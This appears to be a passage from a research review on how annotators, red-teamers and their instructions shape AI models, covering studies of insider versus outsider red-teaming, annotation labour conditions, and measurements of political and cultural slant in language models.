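| Type of rule | In-group annotators who marked it broken | Out-group annotators who marked it broken | p-value |
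|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two kinds of annotator did not really differ. The gap is clear for hate speech, but it could easily be due to chance for stereotypes.

The paper's text gives the combined out-group rate as 30%, but its table gives 39%. The table's figure, used above, is more credible because outsiders marked each kind of rule as broken 41% of the time, and the combined rate should be close to that, though even 39% looks slightly too low.

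If members of the targeted group (insiders) are the right judges, a company that relied only on outsiders would count 41 of every 100 hate-speech conversations as failures instead of 50, missing nearly a fifth of the failures. The odds of an insider marking a hate-speech rule as broken were about 1.4 times an outsider's. That gap is larger than the one between women and men in the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, where the ratio was about 1.2. Belonging to the group that an answer is about seems to matter more than a demographic difference in general. However, only 17% of the conversations were judged by both groups, so differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap between insiders and outsiders.

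Insiders and outsiders differed in what they objected to, as well as in how strict they were. Insiders more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may not have recognised. Outsiders were more likely to object when a user made a prejudiced remark and the chatbot failed to challenge it. They also seemed more willing to excuse an answer because it came with a disclaimer. To judge as an insider would, an outsider would therefore have to look for different things, not just lower the threshold for a violation.

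Many disagreements among annotators had little to do with their identities. They differed over whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it, and over whether a chatbot is to blame when a user has tricked it. Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50). A company could probably settle some of these cases by writing clearer rules, without changing who judges them.

### Insiders and outsiders as attackers

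Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the other half. The researchers expected insiders to know the usual slurs and stereotypes better, which could make their attacks more like those of real malicious users. But insiders were not reliably more successful. They made the chatbot break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders (p = 0.10). Outsiders did slightly better at making it break the specific rule they had been told to attack, with 29% compared with 26% for insiders (p = 0.30).

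This is good evidence against a large difference in success when red-teamers follow detailed instructions. It is weaker evidence about open-ended testing, in which people have to think of a risk before they can look for it. *STAR* told outsiders which group to target, so it couldn't test whether they would have thought of that group themselves.

As with the engineers, insiders and outsiders can succeed equally often and still complement each other by finding different failures. Suppose each group finds 30 of 100 faults. Together they find 30 if their lists are identical, but 51 if the lists overlap only as much as expected by chance. *STAR* reports how often each group succeeded but not how much their discoveries overlapped, which a company would need to know to decide whether to hire both.

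The researchers used the instructions to spread the attacks across combinations of race and gender, which let them detect a pattern that testing one trait at a time would have missed. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any single race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations, including some groups of women who were not White. The researchers had a harder time recruiting people to match these combinations, and fell short of their targets for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men.

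All the participants lived in the United States and attacked the chatbot only in English, so the experiment can't show whether insiders have an advantage in finding failures that appear only in another language. Outsiders may be unable to produce or recognise such failures.

### What red-teamers tried and what users complained about

The researchers also compared their conversations with those from Anthropic's crowdworker study, which Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, and from a three-day public contest at DEF CON in 2023. They added conversations from 2023 in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. A computer sorted a random sample of up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers named the clusters. Nine of the clusters appear here.

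| Subject of the conversation | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| Image analysis and software | 426 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Refusals and AI training | 347 | 128 | 682 | 35 |
| Medical matters and wellness | 124 | 139 | 147 | 564 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 140 | 45 | 1,013 |
| Racism | 54 | 75 | 80 | 645 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 797 | 35 | 39 |
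| Passwords and account security | 83 | 9 | 476 | 10 |
| Personal and financial data | 24 | 122 | 494 | 7 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

Advice and recommendations account for 30% of the conversations that users flagged, and adding image analysis and software brings the figure to 44%. These two categories account for only 100 of the 11,626 conversations in the three red-teaming datasets combined, or less than 1%. Anthropic's red-teamers concentrated on malicious acts, which users rarely complained about.

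This doesn't mean that red-teamers missed nearly half of the chatbot's failures, because they were looking for harm, while a user may flag an answer just for being useless. The clusters also describe what people talked about, not what went wrong, and the red-teaming data includes attacks that failed. Participants in *STAR* couldn't upload files, so they couldn't test how the chatbot analysed an image. Only some dissatisfied users flag answers, so their complaints don't represent all users.

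The comparison shows that red-teaming is a poor substitute for watching how people use a product. A red-teamer told to make a chatbot produce something obviously harmful has little reason to check whether it gives subtly bad advice about a job or a relationship. Recruiting red-teamers from different backgrounds wouldn't help much if they all had the same task.

### Separating the people from their instructions

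The three red-teaming datasets differ in who took part, what the organisers asked for and which models they tested, so the table alone can't show why their topics differ. *STAR*'s instructions told participants to talk about racism, which probably explains why they did so far more often than Anthropic's red-teamers, who had an open-ended request to make the AI behave badly. This explanation is simpler than one based on the participants' race, although the groups did differ: 24% of *STAR*'s participants were Black, compared with 9% of the Anthropic red-teamers who answered its survey.

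To separate the influence of red-teamers' group membership from that of their instructions, researchers have to vary one and keep the other fixed. *STAR* gave insiders and outsiders the same kinds of instructions and found no reliable difference in their success. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the same automated attacker throughout and changed only its instructions.

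The researchers started with instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's. They rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacker used every version against five models, and another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

The amount of harm found varied with the instructions. Switching from one kind of harm to another typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target model. Part of the difference between kinds of harm presumably reflects how well the models resisted each one, whatever the wording. But more specific instructions also led to fewer successful attacks for physical harm and autonomy, while for psychological harm the most specific instructions led to the most.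 Feffer and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker.

An automated attacker has no upbringing or nationality, so these differences can't come from its background. People might respond less to small changes in wording, or fill in gaps from their own experience. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can matter a great deal when team membership stays the same, but not whether they matter more than membership among human red-teamers. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that many reports did not include the instructions. If such a report lists no problems of some kind, readers can't tell whether there were none or the team wasn't asked to look for them.

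### Simulated differences between red-teamers

Some researchers have recently varied the identity of an automated red-teamer instead of recruiting different people. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a system that rewrites test prompts from the point of view of a particular person, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. Personas based on everyday users produced the most varied prompts, often framed as stories or ordinary conversation. That suggests a cheap way to make automated tests more like real conversations with chatbots. But the researchers warn that the personas fall far short of real people's experience and are sometimes stereotypical, so a company that relied on them might only test how it imagines a stay-at-home mother would use its chatbot.

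*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to judging by testing whether AI judges recognise harmful images whose meaning depends on local culture, using more than 10,000 prompts about six parts of the world. Judges without any cultural background in their instructions underrated these harms, but not harms that people anywhere would recognise. Judges given a regional persona mainly noticed harms from that region. Similarly, in *STAR*, insiders noticed indirect references to their group that outsiders tended to let pass. However, the *CuRSE-Bench* prompts were all in English, and none of the six regions was in Africa.

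*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) used several automated red teams to look for bias against women, and found that how discriminatory a model appeared depended heavily on which red team tested it. A company could therefore make its model look fairer, intentionally or not, by choosing a weak red team.

Studies with human red-teamers have mostly recruited people whom earlier exercises left out, without giving a comparison group the same task. *Going PLACES* (2026) recruited people in the Global South to test image generators, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited people in South Korea who face stereotypes for similar work. Such projects can show that local testers find serious failures. To show that other testers would have missed them, researchers would need to give outsiders the same models, time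 and instructions and compare what each group found.

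## Interviews with annotators and red teams

In an experiment such as *STAR*, the organisers decide in advance what counts as a failure and record every one that participants find. In a company, somebody has to decide what counts, employees may not feel free to report failures, and a manager may ignore their reports. Researchers can study these decisions by interviewing the people involved or watching them work. For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a researcher spent 160 hours at two annotation centres and attended meetings where staff passed on clients' new instructions. People interviewed later may have forgotten such changes or may not think them worth mentioning.

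### How managers direct red teams

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI for harm or work closely with those who do. Some worked for technology companies or outsourcing firms, and five were university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

Two of the interviews were trial runs. In the other 15 interviews, 11 participants described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and delays the launch. One red-teamer recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of a test that the engineers defending the product should win, because that would avoid trouble later. Another participant's team paused the sensors that supplied data to a weather-forecasting system. Managers had at first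 wanted to use the team's fake disaster reports to promote the product, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

More varied testers wouldn't have helped with the weather system, because the team had already found the fault. In a milder case in 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite some testers' doubts.

Managers also limited what some teams could look for. At one social media company, four red-teamers divided a list of keywords between them and discussed nothing else. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. A test like this can't catch bad advice that contains none of the listed words. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers".

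Management also affected who did the testing. One project had six junior red-teamers and seventeen senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns. One of the two women said that managers had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about how it affected them. A company's priorities can therefore affect who is on a red team, and so what the team finds.

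These accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others, so friends with similar complaints may be over-represented. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 15 would be compatible with anything from 45% to 92% of red-teamers starting that late. Only one participant was a product manager, so most of the stories about bosses come from their subordinates. The keyword lists may also be largely due to Chinese regulation. Ren and colleagues suggest that women were more aware of fairness problems than men, but two women are far too few to establish that.

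### Clients' definitions and annotators' pay

For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied three online platforms in Venezuela and an annotation firm in Buenos Aires. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents, observed the work and tried some tasks themselves. They also interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people from companies that buy annotation. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's term for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power operates. They argue that this network leads annotators to record the client's view of the world instead of their own.

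Many instructions were written from an American point of view. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and "mail truck" covered only the US Postal Service's vehicles. In one task, annotators had to sort faces into racial groups such as "African American" and "Latinx or Hispanic", which made little sense to many of the Latin Americans doing it. An annotator named Gonzalo said that a client wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would. If he followed his own judgment, the client would mark his work as wrong.

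The platforms checked annotators by showing them the same item twice, comparing their answers with prepared ones, and comparing their answers with other annotators', where the most common answer counted as correct. Annotators who scored badly could lose access to the platform and any unpaid earnings. The Venezuelan annotators earned about $20 a week on average, and said the national minimum wage was about $1 a month at the time. Few could afford to risk that income over a label, and some wrote guides to help one another match the majority's answers.

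If annotators hide their views, a company can't recover them by reweighting its data. Suppose 40% of a group considers a post hateful, but half of those people give the expected answer to protect their scores. Only 20% of the group will rate the post hateful. Giving the group more weight increases its influence, but its ratings still understate by half the share who consider the post hateful.

Annotators' complaints rarely reached the client. At Alamo, they had to pass through team leaders and managers. Most platform annotators had no way to send feedback, although one platform's tasks had room for comments. A client can therefore fail to notice a gap in its own categories. One set of instructions for labelling street scenes covered pedestrians who were sitting down, but only a later update mentioned people lying on benches or on the ground.

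Annotators deferred to clients partly because they feared losing money. Most of those at Alamo also said they would follow the client's opinion when unsure, because the client knew what the system was for. This is reasonable for a task such as labelling vehicles, where consistency matters more than anyone's outlook.

Miceli and Posada did their fieldwork before ChatGPT existed, and most of the tasks they describe involved images, social media posts or search results. Some of the conditions seem to have lasted. Slides from *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a course on data annotation, describe it as common practice to give annotators written instructions with no feedback or questions. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) also examines how clients' needs become annotation tasks, at firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Its Buenos Aires firm is probably Alamo, since it offers the same services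 and pays the same $1.70 an hour, so the two studies are probably not fully independent.

### Why developers rarely plan for diverse annotators

In *A hunt for the Snark* (2023), Kapania, Taylor and Wang used 16 interviews and a survey of 44 AI practitioners to study why the people who commission annotation seldom ask for a wider range of annotators. Participants had thought carefully about annotator diversity but rarely planned their data collection around it. One obstacle was that they couldn't see how annotators were hired.

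Practitioners' idea of good data was another obstacle. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) quotes Kapania and colleagues as finding that practitioners "conflated" diversity with bias and saw it as variability to correct. An engineer in Germany interviewed by Miceli and Posada similarly defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

A company could remove the first obstacle by requiring its vendors to report whom they hire. The second would remain, because a developer who treats disagreement among annotators as error will discard it no matter how varied they are. Treating disagreement as error makes sense when annotators transcribe a recording, where most disagreements are mistakes, but not when they judge whether a joke is offensive.

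People who agree to discuss annotator diversity are presumably more interested in it than their colleagues. If the interviewees rarely act on it, the profession as a whole probably does so even less.

### Religion in a Bangladeshi dataset

In *The disciplinary soul of AI*, Ahmed (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, describes six annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim. They rated more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity, on a scale from one to ten. One post claimed that hijab and peace don't go together and told readers to ban one of them. It didn't explicitly threaten violence or attack a named group, so under the rules it would score two or three. By Ahmed's account, one annotator, a young woman, recognised it as a threat to eliminate a community, but the categories gave her no way to record that.

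Ahmed argues that such rules express a secular Western worldview, although many people base right and wrong on religion. He wants religious scholars and community elders to help decide how AI systems represent their faiths. The scene supports a narrower claim, that rules about explicit threats miss implied ones. They would also miss a coded threat against a trade union, and a rule about implied threats might have solved the problem without changing how the software treats religion.

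He also writes that changing the annotators' faiths and backgrounds changes the machine's verdict 14% of the time, but he gives no source. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the change is due to background. Annotators with the same background also disagree often, so replacing one Muslim annotator with another would change some verdicts too. To measure the effect of background, he would need to subtract the rate of those changes from the 14%.

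The essay claims that the AI industry equates truth with majority opinion, citing a review of more than 300 papers. The review appears to be *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), which Ahmed co-wrote. It covers 346 academic papers and does not examine company practice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, supplied 53% of the papers Munir and colleagues started with but only 5% of those they kept, partly because they filtered its papers more strictly. Kapania and Posada also co-wrote the review, so it isn't an outside check on their earlier work.

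*Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (Rifat, Safir and colleagues, 2024), another paper Ahmed co-wrote, is the closest published study to the scene in his essay. It also had six annotators, three Hindu and three Muslim, but they scored 6,046 YouTube comments from zero to four. The researchers interviewed them together over Zoom afterwards. These annotators were computer science students who had 10 to 12 days and got an extension for their exams, whereas the essay describes a recruiter walking between the desks and annotators who could lose the job over a moment's hesitation. Ahmed may be describing a different project, but the study is not evidence of the pressure he reports.

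The paper does support his point about categories. The students who led the project chose videos about religious conflict, but none of their five categories dealt with faith. They took four from a 1990 paper on cultural violence and drew the fifth from their data. They didn't know how to justify a faith category using the 1990 paper or their computer analysis. Rifat and colleagues found that comments with religious language were a major source of disagreement.

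The annotators still expressed their own views despite the instructions. One Muslim woman scored a comment telling female journalists to wear the hijab as a three, meaning direct violence, and explained that what she wore was her own right. On more than 1,200 comments, about a fifth of the total, at least one annotator disagreed with the others. The project leaders then settled these cases by majority, which erased much of the disagreement. Annotators also didn't simply favour their own group. Muslim annotators rated some anti-Hindu comments as more violent than Hindu annotators did, possibly because they were overcompensating.

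### Do instructions matter more than annotators?

These accounts suggest that annotators' backgrounds may hardly matter. Whoever writes the instructions chooses the categories, decides which answers count as accurate, and can reject annotators who answer differently. A company could replace all its annotators, keep its instructions and checks, and get much the same data. Some experimental evidence supports this. In the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, reward models trained on helpfulness judgments differed from those trained on harmlessness judgments far more than any of the models that Ali and colleagues trained on different groups' ratings differed from each other.

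However, people from different groups can give different answers under the same instructions. In *STAR*, members of a targeted group were more likely than outsiders to judge that hate-speech rules had been broken. Gonzalo pointed out that real posts rarely resemble the examples in the instructions, so the annotator has to interpret them. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to reflect on how their social position affected their judgments of a language model, and learned things that a demographic form would have missed. Being asked to reflect may itself have changed the judgments, though.

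How much room annotators have for judgment also depends on the task. Applying a list of banned words leaves almost none, while choosing the better of two chatbot answers leaves a great deal. Preference data consists of such comparisons, so the fieldwork on platforms probably overstates how far instructions control the annotators who train chatbots. Detailed guidelines and screening tests can reduce the room for judgment in these comparisons.

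Representation also matters among the people who write the instructions, such as OpenAI's staff, who are a small and probably less varied group. Yet changing who writes the instructions might not change them much, because the new writers would also have bosses, professional habits and commercial incentives. Miceli and Posada link some of the racial categories to American anti-discrimination law and clients' wish to avoid legal risk, which would also constrain a Venezuelan employee of the same client. The leaders of the Bangladeshi project were a Hindu and a Muslim from the region, and they still left out religion. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, since regulators would notice only the worst.

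Interviews can reveal these influences but can't measure how strong they are. None of these studies traced the effect of a disputed label on a finished model, so they can't show whether overruling an annotator changed how a chatbot behaves. To compare the influences, researchers could ask two groups to write instructions for the same task, give both versions to annotators from both groups, and train a separate model on each of the four resulting sets of ratings. Comparing the models would show whether changing who writes the instructions or changing who does the rating has more effect.

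## Whose views released models resemble

Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to trace a disputed label's effect on a finished chatbot. Researchers can instead ask a released model the questions that pollsters ask people and check whose answers it most closely matches. Explaining why the model resembles a particular group requires further evidence, which is harder to get.

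### Giving a model an opinion poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers could read off how likely each model was to answer A, B, C or D. They compared these probabilities with the share of people in each of 60 demographic groups who gave each answer.

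Many survey answers have an order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should count for less than a complete disagreement. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving everybody one step along the scale counts as 1. With N possible answers, the match between a model and a group is:

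match = average over all questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount", while the model always gives the third of four answers. To match the model, half the group would have to move two steps and the other half one step, so W is 1.5 and the match is 0.5.

The table shows scores for two OpenAI models. One had only learned from text, and the other had also gone through post-training.

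| Group | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The text-only model best matched the views of moderates and poorer people, while the post-trained one best matched those of liberals and richer people. OpenAI's post-trained models also came closer to the views of well-educated people. The differences between groups are modest. The gap of 0.06 between liberals and the very conservative in the last column would be six percentage points on a yes/no question.

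Every score fell, partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. Such certainty can lower a model's score even when that answer is the majority's. If 60% of a group answers yes, a model that always answers yes scores 0.6, while a model that gives yes and no equal probability scores 0.9. This may be why ada, a small early model, had the highest score with every political and income group.

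OpenAI's post-trained models best matched the views of groups that resemble the annotators it surveyed in 2022, who were mostly young graduates. None of those annotators was over 64, and people aged 65 or older were among the groups that all the models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against reading too much into this resemblance, because OpenAI doesn't disclose who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21 also tuned one of its models with human feedback, but that model still resembled the ones trained only on text.

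### How wording and format change the answers

When researchers test a model's views, the format of its replies alone can produce a misleading result. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested models from seven companies on disputes between countries. One of them, GLM 4, nearly always starts its reply with a new line, so a test that looked only at the chance that its first word was "A" or "B" would have found almost nothing. Another, Yi 1.5, often starts with a bracket. Post-training seemed to have made Yi more favourable to China before the researchers corrected for this, and slightly less favourable afterwards.

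Researchers can also ask a model to state percentages in words instead of reading its probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how often the two methods disagree about a model's most likely answer and cites several earlier studies in which opinions changed depending on how the question was asked.

One remedy is to ask each question many times, in different wordings. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) worded 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites in six ways, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination. This gave 2,160 answers per statement, enough to distinguish a consistent position from random answers.

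Models can take steady positions without having a consistent ideology. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports good evidence that models favour particular policies, but too little that they have a consistent political outlook. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that a single left–right scale isn't enough. On their measures, closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. The two kinds also differ in size and in who makes them, so this doesn't show that secrecy or company policy caused the difference.

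Measurements also go out of date quickly. None of these studies tested the leading chatbots of late 2026, and many of the models they tested are small.

### More variety among people than among models

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel recommendations, instead of a questionnaire, which people seldom ask a chatbot to fill in. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked the best of four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two came from opposite ends of a scale of values, and the fourth was the normal reply of Meta's Llama 3.3.

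Most of the requests concerned two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival", meaning economic and physical security, to "self-expression", meaning individual autonomy. Someone who mentions a loss might get a reply about finding support in their faith, or one about giving themselves time to heal.

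In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales, with the average near the middle. The researchers had 21 models write their own answers to the same requests. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores lay in the area the models covered or beyond it in the same direction. This skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

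Some of the variety among people is probably chance, because each person's position on a scale is based on roughly seven choices, while a model's is based on about three times as many requests. But chance would scatter people on all sides of their average, and it can't explain why every model is on the same side. GPT-4o placed the models' answers on the scales. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, it matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, which seems accurate enough to detect a tilt this large.

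### Makers' ideology and readers' impressions

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for differences between models rather than a shared leaning. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. Then they showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how positively the writer seemed to view the person. Asking for a description resembles what users do, but because each model graded its own, a difference in scores between two models could come from the descriptions or only from the grading.

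How favourably models described political figures varied with the language of the question and the maker's region. American models' answers in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models' answers in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

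Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, took the title of Buyl and colleagues' paper more or less at face value. But Buyl and colleagues measured only the models, not the views of the people who built them, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. One of their results also fits the title poorly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's than to Google's, which few people would have predicted from the politics of the companies' staff.

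In the experiment behind Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants found nearly all the models' answers left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

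These readers saw Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted, whereas in Buyl and colleagues' study Gemini stood out as progressive. The studies used different versions of Gemini and different tasks. A model might write warmly about progressive politicians and still set out both sides of a policy question. Anyone who ranks companies by political bias therefore has to specify which kind of bias they mean.

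### The 2025 executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order is based on the claim that developers build their own ideology into their products.

The companies reply that they are trying to keep political slant out. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure counts all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so the political ones could still be noticeably slanted. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares how well it handles them.

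Even Democrats noticed the slant, which is strong evidence that it exists, but the evidence that developers intended it is much weaker. Training a model to be helpful and inoffensive could shift its politics by accident, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their results can't distinguish such a side effect from a deliberate aim. The slant may also come from the training text, which developers didn't write.

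The order also requires a standard of neutrality. In the essay *AI’s Political Architecture*, one of the researchers behind the reader experiment complained that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, which left the decision to technology executives. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral standard exists and would rather make companies disclose their design choices. Still, when the Polarization Research Lab's team instructed models to be neutral, readers perceived less slant, especially Republicans.

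### Before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model, which has only learned from text, and the chat version they made from it. Comparing the two shows what the model learned from text and what the company added later. Santurkar and colleagues compared davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had built on a newer base model, so their comparison was only a rough one.

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles, so that a general preference for defenders wouldn't look like bias towards one country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model was close to neutral about China, although it had learned mainly from Chinese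 text. The chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

The shift was smaller in the other model families. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The study is therefore convincing evidence that post-training can create a national preference, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

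Ceron and colleagues give more weight to the training text as a source of models' views. They sampled the data behind three open model families and used AI classifiers to find political documents. In the text used to train the base models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In two post-training datasets for one of the families, OLMo 3, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to 1, though these datasets contained less political content overall. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those the models expressed, and most base models already expressed them before post-training.

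The exact ratios are uncertain because only about one document in twenty was political. If the classifiers wrongly called 1% of neutral documents left-leaning and none right-leaning, the true ratio in OLMo 3's main training text would be about 1.3 instead of 1.8. Such errors are plausible, since Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A correlation across eight issues also can't establish that the text caused the stances. Establishing that would require training a model on rebalanced text.

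Both studies could still be right. The web is full of opinions about childcare and the environment for a base model to absorb. It may have absorbed less about which of two countries to blame for an imaginary border clash, so post-training would have more influence on its answer. A base model may also have a preference that the question fails to reveal. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that post-trained models lean further left than their base versions, which would fit a slant that begins in the pretraining text and grows during post-training.

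Even a clean before-and-after comparison of post-training combines the effects of the model specification, the annotators, user feedback and examples written by other models. To separate them, a developer would have to change one at a time. Ali and colleagues did this for annotators and found that swapping one group's ratings for another's moved their models by three to five points. A written instruction alone can also change a model's answers substantially. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China shrank by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other.

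### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim that annotators influenced a chatbot's language is about the word "delves". Its frequency in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.2 per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024, apparently because scientists were writing with ChatGPT. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT's frequent use of the word came from African annotators, since it is more common in Nigerian English.

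Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked collections of English from different countries and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. The check could have missed one, because most of the collections hold about a million words, and "delve" was so rare before ChatGPT that a collection of that size might contain it once or not at all. The little OpenAI has disclosed about its annotators doesn't support the theory either, since the largest groups in its 2022 survey of them were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

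The same paper does offer some evidence that post-training is involved. Llama 2's chat version predicted abstracts written by ChatGPT better than human ones, while the base model predicted them slightly worse. But 201 participants in India showed no significant preference for abstracts with the favoured words. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

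Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa. This time people chose the abstract with more of the words that Llama's post-trained version favours, by 52.4% to 47.6%. Even that slight preference could matter. By the formula for RLHF given earlier, with β at 0.1, a model that initially produced both kinds of abstract equally often would end up producing the preferred kind 72% of the time.

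The preference may not exist, however. The main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although only 213 people supplied them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the share is above zero when it should test whether it is above half. Testing the same figures against half gives p ≈ 0.13, so the result could well be due to chance.

The experiment also could not have confirmed the theory about Africa. It had no comparison group from anywhere else, and the researchers had removed every abstract containing "delve" because people had become wary of the word. They suggest two other explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and may have preferred these words because most were already becoming more popular. Or hurried annotators may treat learned-sounding words as a sign of quality, in which case a company would have got the same result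 by hiring elsewhere.

### The same mismatch in different companies' models

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ghost Annotator* that models from different companies had similar blind spots. This is evidence against annotators being the main influence, because companies with different annotators should then produce models with different blind spots. The researchers had four small models, two from Alibaba and two from Meta, label online comments for hate speech, offensiveness and similar qualities. They profiled each model using the cases where it gave a label that no human annotator had given, then compared these profiles with the annotators' profiles. With profiles from three of the four datasets, every model was most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

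Lai and colleagues suspect that the text both companies train on contains too few African views of what is offensive. If so, adding more African annotators might make little difference. These young men were already the largest group in the dataset used for the comparison.

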